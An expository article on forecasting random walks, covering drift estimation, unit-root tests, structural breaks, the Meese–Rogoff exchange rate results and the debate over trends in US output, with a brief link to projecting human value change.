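# Extrapolating a random walk: when past change predicts future change, and what this means for projecting human values

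## What a random walk is and what can be forecast about it

A random walk is a process in which each value equals the previous value plus an independent random step with mean zero. Forecasters use it as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods. Extrapolation, which projects a past pattern of change into the future, works poorly on random walks because they often contain long rises and falls that carry no information about the next step.

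If a quantity has risen for a long time, should we expect it to keep rising? Economists face this question with exchange rates and national output, and palaeontologists face a version of it when they ask whether a fossil lineage was evolving in some direction. It also arises for value change, meaning a change over time in what people or societies hold to be good or right. (Whether a value change is moral progress is a separate question, which depends on a named standard of improvement.) Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should extrapolate human values, and the worth of such a projection depends partly on whether past value change has a pattern that continues.

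A chart of past values is a poor guide to the future of a random walk, which can seem to follow a trend for long periods. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos list such periods among its typical features in section *8.1 Stationarity and differencing* of their forecasting textbook. Readers can check this by simulating a walk in a spreadsheet. Duke University's teaching page *Random walk model* describes how repeated simulations of the same walk usually produce both upward and downward trends, many of which look significant.

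### The basic terms

A random walk follows the rule

y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t)

where y(t) is the value at time t and e(t) is a random step. The steps are independent of one another and average zero, and their standard deviation s measures their typical size. The winnings of a gambler who stakes one pound on each toss of a fair coin behave in this way. After a lucky run the gambler is ahead, and later tosses do not tend to undo the luck. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2026), in *Random walk*, expand the rule backwards: y(t−1) is itself y(t−2) plus a step, and so on, so that today's value contains every past step at full strength. A trend in such a series emerges, in their phrase, "by accident".

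Drift is a constant average step m, which makes the walk tend to move one way:

y(t) = y(t−1) + m + e(t)

*Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, an article in MATILDA, an online methods journal from Utrecht University, gives the example of a person who tries to learn ten new words of a language every day and counts the total they know. Each day's total is the previous day's total plus that day's gain, which is positive on average but irregular because the person forgets some words.

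A unit root is the property that a disturbance has a permanent effect on the level of a series. In the rule

y(t) = ρ·y(t−1) + e(t)

it is the case ρ = 1. A bank account that pays no interest has this property, since £100 lost today is still missing from the balance in ten years. With ρ = 0.9, by contrast, only 7 per cent of a disturbance would remain after 25 steps.

A stable trend is a fixed path to which a series returns after each disturbance:

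y(t) = a + b·t + u(t)

Here u(t) is a temporary deviation from the path. Daily temperatures between midwinter and midsummer roughly follow this pattern, since a cold week in March does not make July any colder. Economists call such a series trend-stationary.

A structural break is a change in the rule that generates the series, for instance

m = m₁ before some date, and m = m₂ after it

If someone changes jobs and starts putting aside £300 a month instead of £100, there is a break in the drift of their savings account. If the new job pays irregularly, the size of the steps changes too.

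A walk with drift and a stable trend can both look like a rising line with some noise. SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a set of lecture notes, shows 100 simulated values of each, with the same slope and the same size of random term. The series with the stable trend crosses its line often, while the walk turns slowly and stays on one side of a line through its data for long stretches.

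### Three meanings of "no stable structure"

A critic who says a series can't be extrapolated because it has no stable structure could be describing any of three situations. How much a forecaster can predict differs greatly among them.

A series can look disorderly and still return to a stable path after each disturbance. Extrapolating that path then gives a useful point forecast (a single best number), with an error about as large as the series' usual deviation from the path.

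The level may instead wander while the rule for the steps stays fixed. The series then has no path to return to, but a forecaster who knows the typical step size can calculate how far it is likely to move. Extrapolation gives a spread of outcomes centred on the latest value plus any drift, and the spread widens with the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast reaches).

The rule itself may also change. The record then describes a process that no longer operates, so it supports neither a point forecast nor a reliable spread. The forecaster needs other information, such as what caused the old drift and whether that cause is still present.

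In *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon (2014) also distinguish a fixed rule from a changing one. Ordinary random variation and rare extreme draws can both come from a known distribution, whereas an unanticipated shift changes the distribution itself. They consider shifts in the mean usually the most damaging. Extreme draws and shifts can be hard to tell apart at the time. In October 1987 the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by 24.5 per cent, and Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, points out that this was more than five times the standard deviation of its monthly changes. If those changes were normally distributed, a fall that large would occur in fewer than one month in a million. An investor could have concluded either that the rule had changed or that it had always allowed larger falls than a normal distribution does.

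Economists disagree about how much breaks matter in practice. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, regards instabilities as widespread in economic series, including exchange rates, output growth and inflation. The blog post *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) describes an older result by James Stock and Mark Watson, who found breaks in a wide range of US macroeconomic series but little improvement in forecasts from modelling them. These findings are compatible, because a change in the rule may be large enough for a statistical test to detect and still be small compared with the ordinary noise in the next few values. The result is less reassuring about a single large break after the date of the forecast, because no model of past breaks can give its date or size.

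### Deriving the forecast

Take a random walk with drift whose record runs from time 0 to time T, so that it contains T steps. Applying the rule h more times gives

y(T+h) = y(T) + m·h + e(T+1) + … + e(T+h)

The random part of each future step averages zero, whatever happened before. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error for the value h steps ahead is therefore y(T) + m·h, a straight line that starts at the latest value, y(T), and changes by m per step. If m is zero, the forecast for every future step is the latest value, which is called the no-change forecast.

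The forecaster seldom knows m and has to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the average past change, and when one adds up all the changes the values in the middle cancel, which leaves only the last value minus the first:

estimated m = (y(T) − y(0)) / T

Section *3.1 Some simple forecasting methods* of the Hyndman and Athanasopoulos textbook describes the resulting forecast as a line through the first and last observations, extended into the future. The observations in between help to estimate the step size s but not m. Measuring more often does not improve the estimate of m either, because monthly figures for a 25-year period contain twelve times as many steps as annual ones but have the same endpoints.

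The difference y(T) − y(0) equals m·T plus the sum of T random steps, which has variance T·s². Dividing the difference by T gives an estimate of m with a variance of s²/T and a standard error of s/√T. The choice of starting date matters because the estimate uses only the first and last values. Nau shows with the S&P 500 that a line between any two points gives a growth rate, and that the 1950s and the 1970s give very different rates.

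The error of the forecast has two sources, the misjudged drift and the future steps:

error = (m − estimated m)·h + e(T+1) + … + e(T+h)

The estimated drift depends on past steps and the rest on future ones, so the two parts are independent and their variances add. The result is

error variance = h²·s²/T + h·s² = s²(h + h²/T)

Clements and Hendry (2000) derive this formula in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, and section *3.5 Prediction intervals* of the textbook gives its square root. The term h·s² comes from the future steps. Alone, it would make the standard error grow with the square root of the horizon, so a forecast four times as far ahead would be twice as uncertain. The term h²·s²/T comes from the drift estimate and grows faster. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that point uncertainty about the drift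 adds more to the forecast error variance. Simpler treatments, including Nau's, omit the drift term, which makes little difference a few steps ahead but makes long forecasts look much more certain than they are.

The same algebra shows when it is worth extrapolating the drift. The no-change forecast ignores the drift, so its expected squared error is h·s² + h²·m², compared with s²(h + h²/T) for the extrapolation. At any horizon, the extrapolation does better on average only if the true drift is larger than s/√T, the standard error of the drift estimate.

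### A record of 25 steps

Suppose the steps of a series have standard deviation s = 1, and the series has risen by 5 units in 25 steps. The estimated drift is 5/25 = 0.2 per step. Its standard error is 1/√25, which is also 0.2, so the estimate is one standard error from zero and is weak evidence of any drift. If the steps are normally distributed, a walk with no drift ends 5 or more units from its starting point, in either direction, about one time in three. The distance a series has moved is therefore, by itself, a misleading measure of its direction.

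Extrapolating another 25 steps gives a further rise of 5 units. The standard error is √(25 + 625/25) = √50, or about 7.1. A 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 9 units to a rise of 19, and the series has roughly a one in four chance of ending below its present level.

The standard error of the estimated drift shrinks slowly as the record gets longer. If the true drift is 0.1 and the steps have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error, 1/√T, has to fall to 0.05 before the drift is two standard errors from zero. That takes 400 steps. For an annual series, this means four centuries, during which the rule must not change. In general, the number of steps needed is (2s/m)², where m is the drift and s is the standard deviation of the steps, so it depends on the size of the drift relative to the size of the steps.

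This ratio varies greatly between real series. In the table below, the figures for the dollar–euro exchange rate and the S&P 500 come from Nau. Those for the labour force participation rate of women aged 20 to 44 living with a spouse and one child under six come from University of Western Ontario lecture notes. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Series | Average step | Standard deviation of steps | Estimated drift in standard errors | Record needed for two standard errors |
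|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar–euro rate, daily, 1999–2009 | 0.00009 | 0.00775 | 0.6 | about 120 years |
| S&P 500, monthly, 1950–2009 | 0.57% | 4.2% | 3.6 | about 18 years |
| Mothers' labour force participation, yearly, 1968–1998 | 1.2 points | 1.0 point | 6.6 | about 3 years |

The participation rate has by far the clearest drift of the three. It was 64 per cent in 1998, and another 30 years of the same average step would take it to just over 100 per cent, so the drift had to slow or stop eventually, however strong the evidence for it was. Hamaker and Hoekstra point out that a random walk can rise or fall without limit, which a measurement on a bounded scale cannot do. This limit applies to any percentage, including the percentage of people who hold a given moral opinion.

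### How a stable trend differs

When a series returns to a fixed path, a forecaster can estimate the path from every observation and not only from the two ends. The variance of the estimated slope is then about 12s²/T³, where s now stands for the typical deviation from the path. For 25 observations and s = 1 the standard error of the slope is 0.03, against 0.2 for the drift of a walk. Clements and Hendry give the variance of the forecast error as approximately

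s²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

With s = 1 and T = 25, the standard errors compare as follows.

| Steps ahead | Stable trend, estimated | Random walk, drift known to be zero | Random walk, drift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 22.4 |

One step ahead, the forecast errors for the two processes are similar, but at 25 steps the error for a random walk with estimated drift is nearly five times the error for a stable trend. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) shows that when the parameters are estimated, the error variance grows with the square of the horizon for both processes. For a stable trend, this growth starts from a very small base, which a longer record makes even smaller.

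A forecaster often has to choose between a stable trend and a wandering level without knowing which is right. *9.4 Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, fits both models to the number of international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. Both give growth of about 0.17 million visitors a year, but the standard error of that growth rate is 0.009 million with a stable trend and 0.039 million with a wandering level, and the wandering level also gives wider forecast intervals. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos consider it the safer assumption for long horizons because it treats past growth as an average over the period rather than a fixed rate. According to the SMU notes, most economists have found the stable-trend intervals too optimistic. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) warns more broadly that calculated intervals tend to be too narrow,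 because methods often do worse on new data than their fit to the original data would suggest.

The evidence is mixed. When Clements and Hendry applied the two models to British national income from 1870 to 1993, the intervals around the stable trend were generally too narrow, but those for the walk with drift were too wide. The trend line was more accurate than the walk 75 and 100 years ahead, but less accurate 25 and 50 years ahead.

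Their formulas also show how much accuracy a forecaster loses by choosing the wrong method. With 25 observations, a horizon of 25 and s = 1, as before, if the series has a stable trend, a fitted trend line has a standard error of 1.5, and a line drawn from the latest value with the estimated drift has one of 2.4. If the series is a random walk, the fitted line has an error of 8.0 and the line from the latest value has one of 7.1. Switching methods changes the error by about one unit, while switching from a stable trend to a walk changes it by more than four. A forecaster who mistakes a walk for a stable trend therefore loses only a little accuracy but may be far too confident, because regression on a random walk readily produces false trends with small standard errors.

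Structural breaks strengthen the case for forecasting from the latest value. After a sudden jump in the level, such a forecast starts from the new level as soon as the next observation arrives, while a trend line fitted to the whole record stays near the old level for a long time. Clements and Hendry therefore judge the model with a unit root to be more robust than the trend model when breaks occur and the forecaster keeps updating. This advantage holds for repeated short forecasts, but not for a single forecast of a distant date if a break occurs in the meantime.

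## Exchange rates: a series that models struggled to forecast better than "no change"

Exchange rates are the best-known economic series for which the no-change forecast is hard to beat. The major currencies began to float in March 1973, so markets rather than governments set their prices. By the end of the decade, economists had several models that explained these prices by economic fundamentals such as money supplies, national incomes and interest rates. The models fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested them out of sample, meaning on data that had not been used to fit them.

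### The 1983 comparison

Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, and its trade-weighted average against ten currencies. They fitted each model to monthly data up to November 1976 and forecast the rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, up to June 1981, and each time refitted every model and made new forecasts.

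Three of the models were monetary, meaning that a currency loses value when its supply grows faster than the supply of other currencies. The prices of goods adjust at once in the flexible-price model and slowly in the sticky-price model, and the Hooper–Morton model adds trade balances to the sticky-price model. Meese and Rogoff also tried methods that use little economic theory, including autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past values; a vector autoregression, which adds past values of the fundamentals; and a random walk with drift. Finally, they tested the forward rate, the price at which traders agree today to exchange currencies on a later date.

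Meese and Rogoff measured accuracy mainly by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Because they worked with logarithms, it is roughly a percentage of the exchange rate. The table shows the errors for versions of the monetary models that use price levels instead of money supplies, a change they made because the demand for money in the United States had been unstable.

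| Dollar against | Months ahead | No change | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
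| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

No model beat the no-change forecast in any row, and the main versions, which included money supplies, did no better. The result was striking because the monetary models had information that no real forecaster could have had. To forecast the rate for November 1977, Meese and Rogoff gave each model the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates of that month, so errors in predicting the inputs cannot explain the failure.

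Some variants beat the no-change forecast for particular currencies, but none did so consistently. The random walk with drift was about half a percentage point more accurate for the pound at six and twelve months, but much less accurate for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. One autoregression beat the no-change forecast for the yen by 4.8 percentage points at twelve months. The twelve-month results come from less than five years of data, so at most four of those forecasts cover periods that don't overlap. Meese and Rogoff concluded only that the random walk did no worse than the competing models, and they expected a large enough sample to reveal some departure from it.

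The models may have failed because just over eight years of data was not enough to estimate their coefficients. A companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), therefore took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research and tried a wide range of values. The models still performed poorly when forecasting up to a year ahead.

### How trading removes predictable changes

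Suppose traders could tell that the pound was going to rise by 3 per cent next month. They would buy pounds today, which would push up today's price until the expected gain was gone. Next month's change would then depend only on news they had not foreseen. Samuelson (2015) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965. In the theorem, the next change in a price is uncorrelated with previous changes.

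The theorem does not quite give a random walk, because uncorrelated changes need not be independent. Past prices may help predict the size of the next change even if they contain no information about its direction. The argument also has exceptions. Sims (1980) points out in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* that asset prices in a competitive market need not be martingales (series whose expected next value is the present value). Traders may, for instance, demand a predictable gain for holding a risky currency. A currency expected to fall can also attract buyers if it pays a higher interest rate, though differences in interest rates are usually small compared with exchange rate movements.

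Trading explains why information available today does not predict tomorrow's rate, but not why the monetary models failed even with tomorrow's information.

### A random walk driven by fundamentals

Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued in 2005 that a rate can look like a random walk even when fundamentals determine it completely. Their argument starts from the idea that an exchange rate, like a share price, depends on what traders expect in the future:

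s(t) = (1 − b)·[f(t) + b·E f(t+1) + b²·E f(t+2) + …]

Here s(t) is the logarithm of the exchange rate, f is a combination of fundamentals, E marks what traders now expect, and b is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight future fundamentals get. If b is 0.95 and each period is a month, more than half of the weight is on fundamentals at least a year away.

Now suppose that half of each month's change in the fundamentals carries over into the next month:

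f(t+1) − f(t) = 0.5·[f(t) − f(t−1)] + e(t+1)

A forecaster who knows this rule can predict a quarter of the variance of next month's change in f. Substituting the rule into the formula for the exchange rate gives

s(t+1) − s(t) = [e(t+1) + 0.5·(1 − b)·(f(t) − f(t−1))] / (1 − 0.5·b)

Only the term with (1 − b) is predictable, and it shrinks to zero as b approaches 1. When fundamentals rise unexpectedly, traders immediately price in the further rises that usually follow, so those later rises hardly move the exchange rate. With b = 0.95, a forecaster can predict less than 0.1 per cent of the variance of the rate's monthly change. It would take about 4,800 months, or 400 years, of data for an estimate of such a weak relationship to be two standard errors from zero. The result holds only if the fundamentals have a unit root.

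If Engel and West are right, exchange rates should help to predict fundamentals. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, present evidence that exchange rates contain news about future economic conditions. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, accepts that the argument may explain why fundamentals help so little in forecasting, but objects that it does not explain the most surprising part of the 1983 result. He reasons that the monetary models used actual interest rates, which already reflect traders' expectations, so a poor fit must come from unstable coefficients, a wrong specification or some similar fault. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model* disputes the size of b, arguing that in a full model of two economies, a value of one implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals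 that do not match the data.

The models may also have been tested on an unusually bad period. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, find that a model with monetary variables, the US trade balance and measures of global risk now fits the dollar's movements against other major currencies well, though it fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They attribute the improvement to central banks targeting a stated rate of inflation, which leaves less room for self-fulfilling expectations. However, fitting past movements does not show that the model can forecast future ones.

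### Forecasts several years ahead

The companion paper of 1983 also extended the comparison to forecasts up to three years ahead, and the monetary models seemed to beat the no-change forecast beyond about two years. In 1995 Nelson Mark made the first formal case that exchange rates can be predicted over such long horizons. The idea is that an exchange rate can move away from the level that fundamentals imply but tends to return to it slowly. Purchasing power parity is the exchange rate at which goods cost the same in both countries, and Rogoff cites estimates that half of a deviation from it disappears in two to four years.

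A slow return of this kind is very hard to detect over short periods. If a currency is 10 per cent too expensive and half of the gap closes in three years, the expected fall is 0.2 per cent in the first month, 2 per cent in the first year and 5 per cent over the three years. A random walk with a typical monthly step of 3 per cent typically moves 3, 10 and 18 per cent over the same periods. The expected fall therefore grows from about a sixteenth of the typical movement in the first month to more than a quarter over three years.

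Long horizons leave few separate cases to test, though. Thirty years of data contain only ten three-year periods that do not overlap, so a model can do well in most of them by luck. Later tests of forecasts up to five years ahead found no model that consistently beat the no-change forecast. Some favourable studies instead used a random walk with drift as the benchmark, which Rogoff considers much easier to beat, probably because the drift is unstable. Engel and colleagues obtained better long-horizon forecasts by estimating their models on many currencies together, but the improvement looked much smaller against the no-change forecast.

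Part of the dispute is about what counts as success. Some statistical tests adjust for the noise from estimating a model's coefficients, and may show that a model contains useful information even when its actual forecasts are worse than a forecast of no change. *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* argues that the 1983 conclusion holds only for measures that depend on the size of the error. Some models have done better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which is useful to a trader even if they predict the size of the change poorly.

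*Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013) reviewed this literature and repeated many of the comparisons with newer data. It concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the method of evaluation. It found that forecasts worked best in linear models with few coefficients, using either a country's net foreign assets or a Taylor rule, a formula that links a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. The random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat. Because the successful combinations varied, these results give limited help to a forecaster who has to choose a model in advance.

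### Machine learning and the benchmark in 2026

Machine-learning methods can find complicated patterns that the models of 1983 would have missed, but they have not displaced the no-change forecast. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, tested five of them on the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. They refitted each method every month and forecast the next month's rate from December 2024 to May 2026. The no-change forecast had the lowest root mean square error, at 0.0158 Canadian dollars, followed by linear regression at 0.0197 and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at 0.0202.

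Agyekum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that linear regression significantly outperformed the no-change forecast. This cannot be right, because the test they used compares average squared errors, and linear regression's was about 55 per cent larger than the no-change forecast's. There was also little reason to extrapolate a trend from their data. The average monthly change was 0.04 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.47 per cent, so the average was well under one standard error from zero.

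Eighteen forecasts of one exchange rate are weak evidence on their own, and the methods used only past values of that rate. Rogoff had named the Canadian dollar, along with the Australian and New Zealand dollars, as an exception to the 1983 result because these currencies move with the world prices of the commodities their countries export, so a test without commodity prices cannot show whether that exception still holds. But *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) added news about monetary policy and got a similar result within the trading day. None of its machine-learning models beat the no-change forecast of the rate's level at any horizon, though the gap narrowed at longer ones.

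Some results are more favourable. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) reports that variables derived with an AI model have predictive power, which it traces largely to monetary policy. Unlike the models in older studies, an AI model may have learned from its training data how currencies later moved, so its apparent forecasts may be partly memory. The paper tests for memory of the general relationship between exchange rates and economic variables. Agyekum and colleagues' survey of other recent work describes gains for methods constrained by economic theory, but also several cases in which the gains were small or disappeared under stricter tests. For horizons of up to a year, the no-change forecast is still the benchmark for new methods.

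### Forecasting the size of movements

A forecaster who cannot predict the direction of an exchange rate can still estimate how far it is likely to move. In the 1983 comparison, the typical error of the no-change forecast for the pound was 2.6 per cent after one month and 10 per cent after a year. An importer with a bill to pay in pounds next year can use such figures to decide how large a rise to insure against.

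The typical step size also changes over time, and recent movements help predict it, since turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Trading removes a predictable rise but not this pattern, because someone who knows only that a large movement is coming does not know whether to buy or sell. Researchers now often build changing step sizes into the benchmark. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025), for example, compares its models with a driftless random walk whose volatility varies.

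Simple methods are also hard to beat at forecasting volatility. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) tests forecasts for 50 assets, including currencies, 1, 5 and 22 days ahead. As a group, nine foundation models, which learn from large collections of other series, did not outperform eight established statistical models. Only the smallest foundation model had a lower average error than a leading statistical model at every horizon, and the margin was narrow.

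### Why the result may not carry over to moral opinion

The trading explanation applies to prices because traders can profit from a predictable change and, by trading on it, remove it. Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism for moral opinion. If someone expects the public to become more accepting of divorce over the next twenty years, that expectation does not by itself make the public more accepting now. A predictable change in moral opinion could therefore persist for decades after people noticed it. We would need opinion data to find out whether such changes exist, since the record of currency forecasts is little evidence either way.

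## US national output: a stable trend or a wandering level

Traders remove predictable changes from a currency's price, but no similar process stops a country's output from growing along a predictable path. Until the early 1980s, most economists assumed that US output followed a stable trend and that recessions were temporary departures from it. The alternative is that output has a unit root, which means that at least part of each disturbance is permanent. Decades of tests have not settled which view is correct, because sixty or even a hundred years of data can look much the same in either case.

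### What a recession leaves behind

Suppose output normally grows by 3 per cent a year, roughly the US average from 1951 to 1986, and a recession leaves it 5 per cent below its old path. If the path is at 100, output is at 95. Five years later the path has reached 116. If the trend is stable, output catches up, which takes growth of about 4.1 per cent a year over those five years. If the loss is permanent, output resumes its normal growth from 95 and reaches only 110, still 5 per cent below the path.

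Economists argued about this choice in 2009, when the incoming Obama administration forecast a strong recovery from the recession that had begun at the end of 2007. Greg Mankiw doubted the forecast because he thought output probably had a unit root. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman answered that the causes of this recession were temporary. *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected* (Cushman, 2016) recounts the dispute and shows that output did not return to its earlier trend.

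Cushman also measured the forecast error that the wrong assumption would have caused. He fitted several models to the 15 years before the recession and used them to forecast output from the recession's end in mid-2009. His averages imply that a stable-trend model of output alone had a typical error of 7 to 8 per cent over the following years, and one that also included consumption had an error of about 15 per cent. The corresponding models in which every disturbance has a permanent effect had errors of only about 1 per cent.

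One recession cannot settle whether output follows a stable trend. In Cushman's data, output more or less returned to its previous trend after the recessions of 1969–70, 1980 and 1981–82. It did not return after those of 1973–75 and 1990–91, and the recovery from the 2001 recession was ambiguous. A unit root does not rule out a rebound, since a series can have both permanent and temporary disturbances.

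### How false trends arise

A straight line often fits a random walk well. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a line fitted to a random walk without drift typically accounts for about 44 per cent of the variance (an R² of 0.44). A longer record does not lower this figure. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, simulated 1,000 driftless walks of 150 observations each and applied the usual test for a trend at the 10 per cent level. A valid test would have found a trend in about 10 per cent of the walks, but this one did so in 91 per cent.

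The usual test fails because it assumes that the deviations from the line are independent. When the series is a random walk, the deviations wander too, so the 150 observations may contain only two or three long swings. The standard error is still calculated as if they were 150 separate pieces of evidence.

Subtracting the fitted line from a random walk also creates the illusion of cycles. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, Nelson and Kang (1981) showed that the strongest of these cycles lasts 0.83 times as long as the record. A historian would tend to find an 83-year cycle in 100 years of data and a 166-year cycle in 200 years of data.

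Random walks also seem to be related when they are not. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The relationship was significant at the 5 per cent level in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they used five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, it was significant in 96 per cent of cases, and the average R² was 0.59. They estimated that a coefficient would have to be about 11 times its calculated standard error, instead of the usual 2, to count as significant.

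When Granger and Newbold regressed the walks' changes on one another instead of their levels, the rate of false findings fell to between 2 and 10 per cent. The same step made a relationship disappear in their example from real data. A regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) had an R², corrected for the number of variables, of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

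Working with changes is only a partial remedy, because it can hide real relationships. In another of Stock and Watson's simulations, consumers spent exactly their permanent income, so a lasting one-dollar rise in income raised consumption by one dollar. But regressing changes in consumption on changes in total income typically gave an estimate of 33 cents, because many income changes were temporary and consumers ignored them.

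### Testing for a unit root

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed the standard test in the 1970s. The version that allows for a stable trend starts from the equation

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + b·t + c·y(t−1) + e(t)

Here c equals ρ − 1, where ρ is the share of a disturbance that carries over from one period to the next. If c is zero, the level of the series has no effect on its next change and the series has a unit root. If c is negative, a series above its path tends to fall back towards it.

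The economist estimates the equation by regression, usually adding some past changes to allow for short-run momentum, and divides the estimate of c by its standard error. The economist can reject a unit root only if the result is well below zero. Ordinary statistical tables give the wrong threshold, because estimates of c tend to be negative even for a true random walk. In Stock and Watson's simulations, a version of the test without the trend term wrongly rejected a random walk 48 per cent of the time at the ordinary 10 per cent threshold.

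US gross domestic product (GDP) from 1947 to 2007 shows how much the threshold matters. Cushman tested it for a unit root and obtained a statistic of −2.79. In an ordinary normal table, a value that far from zero has a probability of about 0.5 per cent. If output has a unit root, the probability is 20 per cent in the Dickey–Fuller table, and between 33 and 43 per cent in simulations that Cushman matched to the behaviour of US output. The statistic is therefore quite ordinary for a series with a unit root.

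Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser brought this test into the debate over national output in 1982. They applied it to 14 annual US series, including output, wages, prices and share prices, which began between 1860 and 1909 and ended in 1970. They could not reject a unit root in any series except the unemployment rate. Before then, economists had usually relied on informal checks to decide how to treat such series, according to *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*. *Restricted Structural Change and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Papell and Prodan, 2006) summarises Nelson and Plosser as concluding that the series behaved more like a random walk than like temporary departures from a steadily growing trend.

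Failing to reject a unit root is much weaker than showing that one exists. The test assumes a unit root unless there is strong evidence against it, so a short or noisy record will usually not be enough to reject one. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined the evidence by fitting a unit-root model and a stable-trend model to the data and then simulating both. He found that the test had little power to detect a stable trend, even though the two models often describe the economy very differently.

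*Confidence Intervals for the Largest Autoregressive Root in Macroeconomic Time Series* shows the same uncertainty by estimating a range for ρ instead of testing only whether it equals one. The ranges for many of Nelson and Plosser's series are wide. If a range includes both 0.9 and 1, the data are compatible with an economy that recovers half of a loss in under seven years and with one that never recovers any of it.

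### One large break or many permanent disturbances

A structural break can make a stable trend look like a unit root. Suppose output follows a stable path until a crash, then a parallel path 20 per cent lower. A single line fitted to the whole record matches neither path, so output stays on one side of it for long stretches. These long deviations make disturbances look permanent in a unit-root test, although every disturbance except the crash faded. Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that standard tests cannot detect the stable trend in such a case, even with unlimited data.

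Perron therefore allowed for one break in each series, at a date he fixed in advance. In Nelson and Plosser's series, the level could change at the crash of 1929, and in quarterly output since the Second World War, growth could change after the oil price rise of 1973. To keep the comparison fair, he included the break both with and without a unit root. With the break included, he rejected a unit root in 10 of the 13 series where Nelson and Plosser had failed to reject one. In his account, only one or two great events had changed the economy's path, and nearly all other disturbances had been temporary.

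Critics objected that Perron had not chosen the break dates independently of the data. Every random walk has a largest fall. If an economist finds that fall on a chart and allows for a break there, this removes the clearest sign of wandering and makes the rest of the series look more stable than it is. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* was one of several papers in 1992 that treated the break date as unknown.

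Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews corrected for this by making the search for a break date part of the test. They tried each possible date, kept the one that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root, and compared that result with results from the same search on simulated series that had a unit root and no break. This made the threshold for rejecting a unit root much stricter, because the best of many attempts will often look impressive by chance. By Papell and Prodan's count, Zivot and Andrews could reject a unit root in only 3 of the 13 series: real output, output in current prices, and industrial production.

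Later researchers allowed for two breaks. Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell rejected a unit root in five series in 1997. Papell and Prodan rejected it in six by requiring the second break to cancel the first, so that the economy eventually returned to its original path. The table shows how the number of rejections changed as economists tested the unit root against different alternatives.

| Year | Alternative to a unit root | Series in which the test rejected a unit root |
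|---|---|---|
| 1982 | One unbroken trend | 1 of 14 |
| 1989 | A trend with one break at a date fixed in advance | 10 of 13 |
| 1992 | A trend with one break at a date chosen by the test | 3 of 13 |
| 1997 | A trend with two breaks | 5 of 13 |
| 2006 | A trend with two breaks that cancel out | 6 of 13 |

Even when a test rejects a random walk, the result can be interpreted in more than one way, because a random walk with one large temporary slump can produce the same result as a stable trend with one permanent break. Papell and Prodan cite Christian Murray and Charles Nelson, who argued that the Great Depression was temporary and the other disturbances were permanent, which is almost the reverse of Perron's account.

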